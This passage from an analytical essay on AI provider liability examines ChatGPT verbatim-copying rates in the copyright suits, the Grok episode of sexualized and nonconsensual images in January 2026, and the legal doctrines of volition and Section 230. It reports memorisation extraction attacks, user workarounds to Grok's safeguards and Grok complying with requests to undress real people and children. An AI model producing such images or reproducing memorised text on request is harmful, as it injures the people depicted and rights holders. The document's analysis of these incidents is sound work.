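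The row on articles comes from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the news cases, and the two rows on books in ChatGPT come from OpenAI's 2026 memorandum of the same title in the authors' case. The Copilot row comes from Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026).

By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates: 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News group, 0.00002% for the magazine and website publisher Ziff Davis, 0.000008% for the Center for Investigative Reporting and 0.000002% for The Intercept. The Times figure is the most informative because it nearly matches the figure from OpenAI's expert, even though the Times had reason to count high and OpenAI had reason to count low. The other rates may be calculated from different totals. A rate of 0.000002%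 would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so The Intercept's expert must have searched a larger pool.

That pool was probably the 108 million, the sum of the two sets of logs that the court ordered. If so, it includes conversations from before the filter. OpenAI counts 68 alleged copies across the 108 million in the parties' opening expert reports on the news cases. Subtracting the 24 from the later sample of 20 million leaves 44 in 88 million, or roughly 0.00005%. For books, the same calculation gives 17 in 88 million, or roughly 0.00002%. Both rates are lower than those in the later sample. This is weak evidence that copying was not much more common before the filter, because the experts may have defined a copy differently and the older logs are only those that survived.

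Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, also runs on OpenAI's models, but its rate for books is about four times ChatGPT's by OpenAI's count and ten times by the authors' count. Microsoft may have deployed the models with weaker safeguards, Copilot's users may ask for different things, or the experts may have counted differently. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft adds that its opponents' expert, Shawn Shan, found no matches for 202 of the 212 books.

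The copied passages are short. OpenAI reports that the longest copies of news articles were 29 and 43 words. Twelve of the 14 copies of books were 32 words or fewer, the other two were 67 and 122 words, and none was more than 0.017% of its book. Some of these may be too short to infringe copyright, and OpenAI notes that deciding whether a particular output infringes would take a separate analysis. A count of verbatim passages also leaves out close paraphrase, which the publishers also complain about.

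If the 20 million conversations are a random sample, then allowing for chance, the plausible range around the count of 24 copies is about 15 to 36, which still rounds to one or two per million conversations. ChatGPT has produced tens of billions of conversations, and at the sampled rate, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 copies.

The harder problem is deciding which conversations to count in the total. Nearly all the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the plaintiffs' articles, and a request for a recipe adds to the total without testing any safeguard. The articles' age makes this worse, because few people ask a chatbot for the text of old news stories. By OpenAI's count, more than 95% of the Times articles in the suit appeared before November 2015 and two-thirds before 1981.

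Suppose all 24 copies were responses to requests for an article's text. If one conversation in 1,000 contained such a request, ChatGPT complied 0.12% of the time. If one in 10,000 did, it complied 1.2% of the time, and if one in 100,000 did, 12%. The 24 copies are therefore consistent with a model that almost always refuses and with one that provides the text about one time in eight. The number of requests for articles would be a far more informative denominator than the number of all conversations, but the published rates don't use it.

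### Prompts about the articles and prompts to extract them

The experts also ran their own tests, which avoid this dilution because every prompt concerns a plaintiff's work. OpenAI's expert submitted prompts about 710 of the publishers' articles, chosen at random, and none of the more than 68,000 outputs copied an article. This comes close to measuring the failure rate on ordinary requests, from people who are curious about a subject and do not ask for the text.

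The true rate of copying could be above zero even though an expert found no copies in 68,000 outputs. If the rate were 0.0044%, a test of that size would still find no copies about one time in twenty, assuming that the outputs are independent. Since 0.0044% is 37 times the rate in the logs, the test is too small to confirm the log figure, though it does rule out rates much higher than 0.0044%.

The outputs are also not independent. The expert got about 96 for each article, and a model that has not memorised an article won't copy it in any of them. Counting each article once, the result is consistent with ChatGPT copying as many as 0.4% of articles when someone asks about them, or about 45,000 of the 10.8 million works the publishers are suing over. The publishers' own experts say that only 6.3 million of those works were in the training data. If OpenAI's expert drew evenly from all 10.8 million,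 the models probably never saw about four in ten of the test articles.

A second OpenAI study measured how much text a determined person could extract. The expert sent over 9,400 prompts designed to make the model repeat 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets, and recovered 2.3% of the text on average. That is reasonable evidence about a typical article, but if one article in ten were easy to extract, a sample of 19 would include none of them about 13% of the time. The same average could also come from recovering 44% of one article and nothing from the other eighteen.

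The publishers' experts used far more prompts, over 250 million, and had access to unreleased models and to settings that ChatGPT's users don't have. OpenAI reports that they recovered part of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those. It presents this as a failure despite extreme effort, which fairly describes the service that the public uses. But the result is only a minimum for what the models retained, since a passage may be in the model even if no prompt brought it out. The percentage of works is also small only relative to the size of the archive, since just under 2.6% of 10.8 million articles would be more than a quarter of a million.

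In the authors' case, Shan made about 5.3 million attempts, and fewer than 1% produced a match of 30 words. The longest unbroken copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI points out is 0.62% of the book. That passage is about fifteen times as long as the longest copy of a book that OpenAI's expert found in real conversations. The user's effort therefore makes a large difference, and so do the safeguards on the public service.

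Freeman and colleagues tested models from four companies on the same articles and found that OpenAI's were less prone to copying than those of Meta, Mistral and Anthropic. Models with more than 100 billion parameters memorised significantly more than smaller ones, and passages that appeared many times in the training data were the easiest to recover. The comparison between companies left out articles for which a GPT or Claude model refused or a filter stopped the answer. A filter against copying tends to stop the best-memorised articles, so excluding them makes a model appear to have memorised less than it has, although the blocked copies did no harm to the copyright holder.

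The models at issue in the authors' case run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has replaced them all, so none of the figures here describes ChatGPT as it is now.

### Lost logs and undisclosed attempts

The publishers say that the logs are incomplete. In an earlier request for sanctions (penalties for misconduct in the case), they alleged that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs on 24 occasions, making them unsearchable, according to MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI*. Wang put off a decision on sanctions in March 2026. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers filed a new motion in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. They say they learned this when they questioned an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco,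 under oath a second time. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) quotes the passage, but the public version blacks out what he admitted.

OpenAI denies the charge. In its August reply, it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The dispute was unresolved when the parties filed their September motions.

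Missing logs distort a rate only if there are many of them or if they differ from the rest. If OpenAI had deleted a tenth of all logs at random, the rate would not change. Copying would have to be eleven times as common in that missing tenth as in the surviving logs to double the overall rate. This is possible if users deleted the logs, since someone who had used ChatGPT to read articles without paying might be more inclined to erase the conversation. There is less reason to think that compressing old files would mainly affect those with copied text.

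The alleged search tools matter more because searching every log for the publishers' text would have found all or most of the copies, without any need to estimate from a sample. If the publishers are right that OpenAI could have run such a search, OpenAI is partly responsible for the reliance on samples. A court can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but under the federal rules it must first find that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

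Plaintiffs hold back evidence as well, and in one case a court has let them. Disney and other studios are suing Midjourney, an image generator, over pictures of their characters. Midjourney asked for all the prompts the studios had tried while preparing the complaint, and on 15 June 2026 the court refused. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet explains in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the studios must give the prompts behind the pictures in the complaint and the other pictures that appeared alongside them. The prompts they left out are "work product", material prepared by lawyers for a lawsuit, which American courts protect strongly because it reveals the lawyers' thinking.

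As with Exhibit J, nobody can tell whether an output came from a weak safeguard or a persistent user without knowing how many attempts failed. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to ask how difficult it was to get the model to produce a copy. As a partial remedy, she suggests that once a provider offers evidence of its safeguards, the plaintiff should have to do more to show that those safeguards failed.

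The ruling may do less damage than it seems. Midjourney hosts its own service, so its logs should contain the studios' failed prompts, and the judge said that nothing stops it from looking for them. The developer of a downloadable model would have no such logs to search. The parties are also working out how to sample tens of millions of subscribers' prompts that relate to the studios' works. That sample would have the total that the ChatGPT rates lack, because it starts with people who were asking for something close to the plaintiffs' property. The studios made far fewer attempts themselves.

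OpenAI made a similar request in March 2026 for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the Times's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also says that the plaintiffs' lawyers did not disclose that they had funded one of the key studies they cited, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted a motion to strike on 6 October. OpenAI paid for the tests of 710 and 19 articles too, but did so openly.

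Judge Stein had not ruled on the September motions by early November, as Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, Axios expected him to decide within months whether some or all of the case should go to trial in 2027.

### User intent and provider fault

A log contains the prompt as well as the answer, so in principle the 24 conversations could show what those users wanted. The closest OpenAI's brief comes to analyzing intent is in its response to the publishers' separate claim that OpenAI concealed its copying by removing authors' names and copyright notices. OpenAI's expert examined the 68 alleged copies and concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them.

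If he is right, few of these users were in the position of Cohen's blameless storyteller, who receives a page of Dr. Seuss without recognising it. But someone who asks what a particular editorial argued, and gets its opening sentence word for word, knows the source without having asked for a copy, and has done nothing wrong. The five remaining conversations are the most likely to contain unrequested copying, and the 63 may include other cases.

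Some people do seem to have wanted free articles. The publishers' brief lists customised versions of ChatGPT that outsiders had built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". Someone who chose one of these tools was fairly clearly trying to get around a paywall. Because OpenAI hosted the tools, the names are also evidence of what it could have noticed, but the names don't show that the tools worked.

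OpenAI's strongest evidence on its own conduct is the list of safeguards in its brief in the authors' case. It says it has removed duplicate passages from its training data since at least 2019, because repetition is a main cause of memorisation. It trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also checks outputs, as they are generated, against an index of passages that its models tended to repeat in internal tests. These are sensible precautions, and the rates in ordinary use are what one would expect if they mostly worked. But the index also shows that OpenAI knew its models tended to copy certain passages, so it can't easily claim to be surprised when they copy one. The publishers will want to know how long OpenAI had the test results before it added the filter.

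Copyright law does not require the plaintiffs to prove a rate. One infringing copy can be enough for direct liability, and the contributory claims depend on how much of that doctrine remains after the Cox ruling. The rates matter because they may indicate purpose and knowledge, and because they affect how seriously to take the harm.

On that evidence, ChatGPT very rarely copies the plaintiffs' work for people who are doing something else, which counts in OpenAI's favour. With great effort and the right access, experts can extract some text from a small share of works. This is little help in judging OpenAI's fault towards ordinary users, because the experts generally needed a copy of the work before they started. Between these cases is the reader who simply asks for an article. OpenAI says its internal evaluations found the refusal training "enormously successful" in such cases, but gives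 no figure in the brief. The 20 million logs should contain both the refused and the granted requests. An expert could count them and calculate the refusal rate, with much less work than 250 million prompts required.

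## What does the Grok image episode show?

Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases needed a court order to see the logs, but Grok posted the pictures it made for X users publicly, so researchers could collect and count them. In January 2026, several groups estimated that between two-fifths and two-thirds of the pictures were sexualized. Compared with one or two copied passages per million conversations, that share looks like proof that someone was at fault, but it is harder to say who, because the groups counted different things and X changed who could use the tool shortly before the share of sexualized pictures fell.

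### From the edit button to the block

xAI, which owned X at the time, launched its image generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025 with the "Spicy" mode for adult content. Users then asked the @Grok account on X more and more often to undress people, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European NGO. On 29 December X added a feature for altering real photographs, as Newswav reported. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), from one of the lawsuits over the episode, describes an "edit image" button that let users change a picture in an existing post. They could also tag @Grok in a reply and type what they wanted, and Grok posted the result in the same thread.

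On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), dates the surge in Grok's image posts to those two pictures. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. Musk's posts may well have caused much of this fourteenfold rise. But Grok's editing feature was only two days old, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from the feature and how much from his posts.

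French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. At about the same time, the @Grok account posted a public apology for sexualized pictures of two girls, so X's staff could have read it. X left image generation through @Grok open to everyone until 9 January (8 January according to the Times), when it limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 12 January, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its own investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

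On 14 January X announced "technological measures" to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The block also applied to paying subscribers, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). DW reported that X also said it would restrict some pictures of real people based on the user's location.

The editing block covered only the @Grok account. On 15 January, Grok's separate app and website still made photorealistic nude pictures of real people, according to Futurism's running timeline. *Grok'd*, an analysis that month by the Centre for Information Resilience, a research group, found that the website required no login and checked ages with a tick box. On 20 January, AI Forensics still found Grok producing sexualized pictures of individuals.

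xAI had a filter for one service but left the app largely unfiltered, which is evidence against the company. It could answer that the app offered adult content on purpose, so a filter there had to tell real people from imaginary ones, which is harder than refusing every request for a bikini image. But xAI created that difficulty by choosing to offer adult pictures and photo editing in the same product.

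### How the counts differ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the Center counted a photorealistic picture as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the pictures (65%) as sexualized and judged that 101 of those showed children, according to the Center's table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

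Scaling up from the sample gives about 3 million sexualized pictures, including about 23,000 that appear to show children. Sampling error is small for the first figure and puts the second between 19,000 and 28,000. A bigger concern is whether an AI tool can judge the age of a person in an AI-generated picture. The Center didn't examine the prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures that Grok made from text alone.

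Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January through two AI models. One picked out pictures showing women, the other judged whether a picture was sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's pictures were sexualized images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million pictures to get 1.8 million such images.

The earliest of these counts is in Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* (2026), also for AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January without filtering by content, and used one of Google's models to describe each. Based on those descriptions, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 pictures confirmed the proportions. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok. The later policy brief describes all of these posts as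 prompts for images, but in the original analysis a model classed only about a quarter that way. The rest were mostly questions or other requests.

| Who counted | Sample | Dates | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 pictures | 29 December to 8 January | Sexual pose or situation, revealing clothing or sexual fluids, on anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 pictures | 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
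| Bouchaud | 20,000 pictures | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The estimates differ mostly because of their definitions. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all the pictures, close to the Times's 41%. The Center's figure is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts poses and fluids as well as clothes. It also covers the busiest days. The Times aimed for a conservative estimate and counted only pictures that passed both of its models.

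*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) reports a much lower rate, about 3%. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, sampled public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after the restrictions, and examined 50,041 in which Grok had made a picture. They counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. The 65% figure used a different measure and covered a different period, so the gap between the two doesn't show how much the restrictions achieved. The researchers say they cannot tell whether abuse rose or fell.

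Their procedure gives a reason for caution about the January counts. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, but a human annotator who reviewed every one confirmed only 1,526, or 58%. The January studies relied on AI labels with, at most, spot checks by hand. Their error was probably smaller, because spotting a bikini is easier than judging whether a user asked for an intimate picture of a real person.

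### Sexualized pictures and unlawful ones

The Center's definition of a sexualized image would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and the pictures that adult performers requested of themselves to benefit from the attention. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* suggests that the performers' pictures made up a sizable part of the visible feed by 9 January. Nobody has counted how many of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented.

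Fontana and colleagues tried to judge consent from the wording of users' requests. In 57 of their 1,526 cases the user wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 the user wrote about someone else. This suggests that requests to Grok for intimate pictures of real people usually lacked the person's consent. The finding doesn't apply to the January totals, which include pictures of invented people.

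A nonconsensual picture may be legal, depending on the country and what the person is shown wearing. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate deepfakes. Senator Ted Cruz, who co-sponsored it, called many of the Grok posts a clear violation, but Indicator doubts that the act's removal rules cover bikini pictures. British law, as CIR describes it, covers pictures that expose breasts, buttocks or genitals, including through underwear or through transparent or wet clothing. A picture of a stranger in an ordinary bikini could therefore be legal in both countries, but the same picture could be a crime in Britain if the fabric were made transparent. Much stricter laws apply to sexual images of children, though a software estimate of someone's age is not a legal finding.

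The counts also miss some harm. AI Forensics points out that a picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab can violate her as much as one that puts her in a bikini, but none of these totals would include it. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State imagery, which French and German law strictly regulates.

So 3 million is a poor estimate of the number of unlawful pictures, and no good estimate exists. Even if only one in ten of the Center's pictures had been a nonconsensual intimate image, Grok would have posted 300,000 of them in eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual content about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

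### What users asked for

The requests are strong evidence that users bear responsibility. In Bouchaud's sample, 95% of the posts that mentioned @Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Common words in the image prompts included "her", "remove" and "bikini". The Guardian reported that a researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts and found that nearly three-quarters asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. It also described users coaching one another on wording.

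CIR collected 1,641 requests from a single hour on 7 January. Of those about women, 98% were sexualized, compared with 66% of those about men, who were more often targets of mockery. X's limits on data access forced CIR to search by theme and keyword, and searching for abusive phrases overrepresents abusive requests. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how common such requests were, though the sample is good evidence of what they looked like.

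Users requested the overwhelming majority of the harmful pictures. The episode resembles the invented service C, whose model did whatever people asked, much more than service A, whose model misbehaved unprompted. The comparison is incomplete because the three January counts include only pictures that Grok produced. Refused requests are missing from both the total and the harmful part, so the published shares cannot give a failure rate.

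Persistent abusers made many of the later pictures. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 users who appeared more than once accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for 20%. Only subscribers could use the tool through @Grok in that period, and the January surge probably involved a wider range of users. Bouchaud's 20,000 pictures came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each over eight days. CIR also saw prolific accounts on 7 January. Only six of the top twenty had joined in 2025, although CIR had expected many to be new accounts opened to avoid detection.

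The concentration of cases in a few accounts is usually a reason to blame users, and the nine accounts deserve blame. It is also a reason to hold the provider responsible, because the provider can see which accounts keep asking. If X had suspended each account after its first confirmed case in the Delft sample, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%), provided the users did not open new accounts. The remaining 55% were each user's first confirmed case, and only refusing the request would have prevented them.

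### What the provider could have refused

AI Forensics reports that in early January "simple and straightforward" prompts were enough to get undressed pictures from Grok, and that users didn't need to get around the system. More than half of the requests in the hour CIR examined repeated the same or similar phrases, often copied and pasted, so a filter on a few dozen phrases would have caught many of them. The filter would not have worked for long on its own, because users find new wordings. The Delft study shows that they can also avoid explicit words, for instance by attaching a picture of a costume and asking Grok to put it on someone.

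CIR observes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana were "far less visibly abused at scale" than Grok, and takes this as a sign that basic safeguards work. But this comparison covers only visible abuse. Grok's pictures appeared in public threads and the others' mostly in private chats, so abuse of ChatGPT would be harder to see even if it were just as common. According to Indicator, Wired found that people had used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make nonconsensual sexualized images.

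A Reuters test avoids that difficulty by sending the same requests to each model. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine reporters prompted Grok after X announced its curbs on public output. They used photographs of fully clothed colleagues and friends, and often wrote that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts, according to TechStory, and in 17 of those cases the reporters had said they meant to degrade the person. Of 43 later prompts, 29 succeeded, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time.

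Grok failed on 82% of the reporters' prompts at first and 67% later, though with so few prompts a drop that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test was small, and the reporters chose the prompts and did not ask for full nudity. But those limits cannot explain the gap between Grok and three rivals, which failed on none. The test also shows that a company could have recognised these requests, because the reporters said outright in many of the prompts that the subject objected.

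### Why the pictures became rarer in mid-January

The most quoted evidence against xAI is a fall in the share of Grok's pictures that showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics put the share at about half in its first sample and below 10% by 13 and 14 January. If users kept asking for the same things, and Grok had previously complied with all requests for such pictures, it would have had to start refusing about nine in ten of those requests to produce that fall. On this reading, xAI could have used an effective safeguard all along but did so only when regulators intervened.

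But the limit to paying users also changed who was making the pictures. Before 9 January, verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22% of them. Afterwards they made virtually all of them. If 10% of verified users' pictures and 65% of everyone else's had always shown people in minimal attire, the overall share would have fallen from 53% to 10% without any change in what Grok refused.

The timing adds to the doubt. X announced its block on the evening of 14 January, according to Gizmodo, so AI Forensics measured the low share just before the announcement or on the same day. xAI may have switched on filters without saying so, as AI Forensics suspects. Public attention could also have deterred some users, or the trend could have been fading on its own. Around 9 January, Indicator had predicted that the bikini requests would soon die down.

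Some evidence does favour the filters. Conger and colleagues found that after the block the @Grok account largely ignored requests to dress women in bikinis, though it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The paywall cannot explain this change in refusals. In a statement from the North Carolina Department of Justice, the state attorneys general who wrote to xAI also accepted that its measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images.

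AI Forensics already knows which pictures in its first sample came from verified users, and that data could settle much of this. If about half of those pictures also showed people in minimal attire, the paywall can't explain the fall, but if only a tenth did, it could explain nearly all of it.

This uncertainty matters less to the question of fault than it may seem, because the company's own decisions probably brought the numbers down either way. Limiting a feature to subscribers is also a safeguard, though it changes the mix of requests instead of the failure rate, and X could have applied it in December. The confound does leave open how much ordinary use the company would have had to restrict to get the same reduction. A filter that refuses to undress strangers has almost no effect on ordinary users, while a paywall also shuts out nonsubscribers who want harmless images such as birthday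 cards. The paywall also let paying customers keep requesting the same pictures for five more days, which critics described as selling the abuse.

### xAI's answer and the plaintiffs' allegations

xAI and X have blamed the users from the start. Musk wrote on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". X's safety account, the same day, threatened suspensions and legal action, and offered no fix, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). In July xAI even sued a user, as Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reported.

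The companies, by then part of SpaceX, gave their fullest defence on 23 November, when Oregon and Virginia sued them. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the statement. In it, the company described people "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said that it had promptly tightened its protections and that classifiers now screen every prompt and output.

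The statement concerns sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people. It may be partly right about those, since CIR's analysts found two workarounds for making abusive images of children within 15 minutes on 9 January, which implies that some safeguards existed. It doesn't explain the far more numerous bikini pictures, which users could make without a workaround. Screening in November also doesn't show what the company screened in January.

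The statement mentions action against accounts but doesn't give the number of suspensions. According to Oregon's complaint, xAI and X sent 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects tips about child exploitation in the United States. Oregon cites the increase as evidence of weak safeguards, but xAI could argue that it reflects diligence, because a company that looks harder also reports more. The quality of the reports is a clearer problem. Of the more than 135,000 that xAI has sent since the start of 2025, fewer than 13,500 were initially actionable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

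The plaintiffs allege that the company wanted this traffic, though no court has yet decided whether they are right. Oregon alleges that "Spicy" mode was meant to help distinguish Grok from its competitors, and that Grok lacked standard protections such as adequate testing before release and filters on prompts and outputs. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits". In its complaint, Baltimore emphasizes Musk's role, including his comment "Perfect" on the picture of himself in a bikini.

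Some of the evidence does not depend on the lawsuits. Indicator counted at least 30 public posts in which Musk celebrated Grok's users and features on 7 and 8 January, at the height of the flood of images. It also cites a CNN report that he had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools at a meeting shortly before the episode. Joking about bikini pictures is different from telling people to undress strangers, and whether such promotion amounts to inducement depends on the copyright tests. But it makes it harder for xAI to claim that it played no part in creating the demand.

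The most specific claim comes from a class action for three young women whose childhood photographs a man turned into abuse images. He allegedly used another company's app that ran on xAI's servers, so safeguards on X would not have stopped him. The women's lawyers at Lieff Cabraser allege that Grok's system prompt instructed the model to assume "good intent" when a user wrote "teenage" or "girl". Such an instruction has an innocent explanation, since people often call adult women girls and a model that refused every prompt containing those words would be useless for many ordinary pictures. It would be much harder to defend in a product that also offered a mode for sexual content. xAI keeps its own system prompts, so the allegation about their wording should be among the easiest in the case to check.

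## Did the user or the company make the output?

A court must first decide whether the user or the company made the harmful output. If the company made it, the company is directly liable, and the tests for helping someone else's wrongdoing don't apply. If the user made it, the plaintiff must meet one of those tests to hold the company liable, and for copyright the Supreme Court left only two in Cox v. Sony. The studios suing Midjourney have pleaded direct and contributory liability in the alternative, so they have a case whichever way the judge decides.

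Who made the output also affects how much a low rate of harmful outputs helps a company's defense. If the company made an infringing copy, showing that it rarely does so helps little. Outside copyright, making the output is often not enough for liability. For example, Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

### The photocopier and the remote recorder

American copyright lawyers look for *volitional conduct*, meaning the act that causes a particular copy to exist. The idea comes from a 1995 case about Netcom, an internet provider whose computers automatically stored and passed on Scientology texts that a critic had posted. The judge held that Netcom did not directly infringe, because it only ran a system that copied whatever people sent through it.

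A copy shop illustrates the distinction. The shop makes the copy when an employee copies a textbook for a customer, but the customer makes it when they put the book on a self-service machine and press the button.

In Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings (2008), a federal appeals court in New York applied this reasoning to the cable company Cablevision, which let subscribers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. Television companies sued for direct infringement only, and Cablevision agreed not to argue fair use, so the case depended heavily on who made the recordings. The judges held that the subscribers did. They saw a significant difference between asking an employee to make a copy and giving a command to a system that carries it out automatically. Cablevision chose which channels to carry but not the programmes on them, and the judges contrasted this with video on demand,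 where the company selects each title. They left open whether a company might contribute so much to a copy that it should be directly liable even though someone else made it.

Justice Antonin Scalia drew the same contrast in his 2014 dissent in American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo, a case about streaming broadcast television. He wrote that a photocopier and a video-on-demand service both respond automatically to the customer, but the video service chooses the content.

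A hosted model resembles a photocopier in that no employee decides how to answer a prompt. But a photocopier's user supplies the original, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT for the text of an editorial usually doesn't have it, and the words come from what OpenAI put into the model. The provider's best reply is to compare itself to Cablevision, since it gathered billions of pages, much as a cable company takes whole channels, without choosing that editorial in particular. The comparison is strained, because Cablevision passed on what broadcasters sent, while a developer collects the works itself and decides how to train on them. OpenAI says it removes duplicate passages to reduce memorisation, which implies that its choices affect the output.

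In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley expect courts to treat a company's design of a model as volitional, even if nobody there decides how to answer a given prompt. They add that a court must still ask whether the company made a false statement of fact, which can depend on the prompt. If someone asks "What can you tell me about Brian Lee?" and the model invents a robbery, the company has made a false accusation. The same is probably true if the prompt asks what crimes Lee has committed. But if the user asks for a story about a robbery by someone named Brian Lee, the result is fiction, and the user knows it. A user who then passes the story off as true is the one who defames him. A request for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery is harder to classify, because the user may want an invention or may believe the charge.

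### Section 230

An American company facing a claim outside copyright may have a complete defence if someone else provided the content. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". Someone defamed on a social network can therefore generally sue the author of the post but not the network. The section doesn't affect intellectual-property law, so it can't help OpenAI against The New York Times, but it could matter a great deal in a suit over a false accusation or a fake nude.

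In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that an AI summary is much closer to a newspaper than to a phone company, because the system rewrites other people's words. A newspaper chooses its words and is liable for them, while a phone company carries whatever its customers say and is not liable for it. Section 230 let internet companies behave a little like both.

Henderson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary chatbot answers, but they treat protection as a matter of degree. A system that only quotes web pages resembles the search-result snippets that courts have already protected, though its choice of quotation can still cause harm. One such system answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical website. A system that finds pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify because it can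 add claims that none of the pages contains. When the model reuses text that the user typed in, the service is closer to hosting other people's words. A site that only hosts another firm's model probably keeps the protection even if the developer doesn't.

Under this reading, a company that pays contractors to write good answers for training is more likely to lose the protection, because the outputs look more like its own speech. Ratings from ordinary users would not have this effect, but malicious users can manipulate them more easily. Henderson and colleagues worry that the law may therefore discourage the safer method.

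Jess Miers, a lawyer whom Henderson and colleagues cite, argues that Section 230 should cover generated text because it derives from other people's writing. But Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, and its two drafters have said much the same.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about recommendation systems. In August 2024 a court in Philadelphia revived Anderson v. TikTok, a suit over a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended. The judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so section 230 did not protect them. If choosing other people's videos is the company's own speech, composing new sentences should be too. But in 2025 an appeals court in Virginia held that section 230 did protect Facebook's recommendations. Character.AI, sued in Florida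 over a 14-year-old's suicide, did not rely on section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech, and in May 2025 the judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from section 230, but that Congress ended without passing it. Henderson and colleagues point out that the need for an exclusion suggests the section might otherwise apply, so the bill is ambiguous evidence about existing law. Reform was still under debate when Schneier wrote in June 2026.

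### Song lyrics and simple prompts

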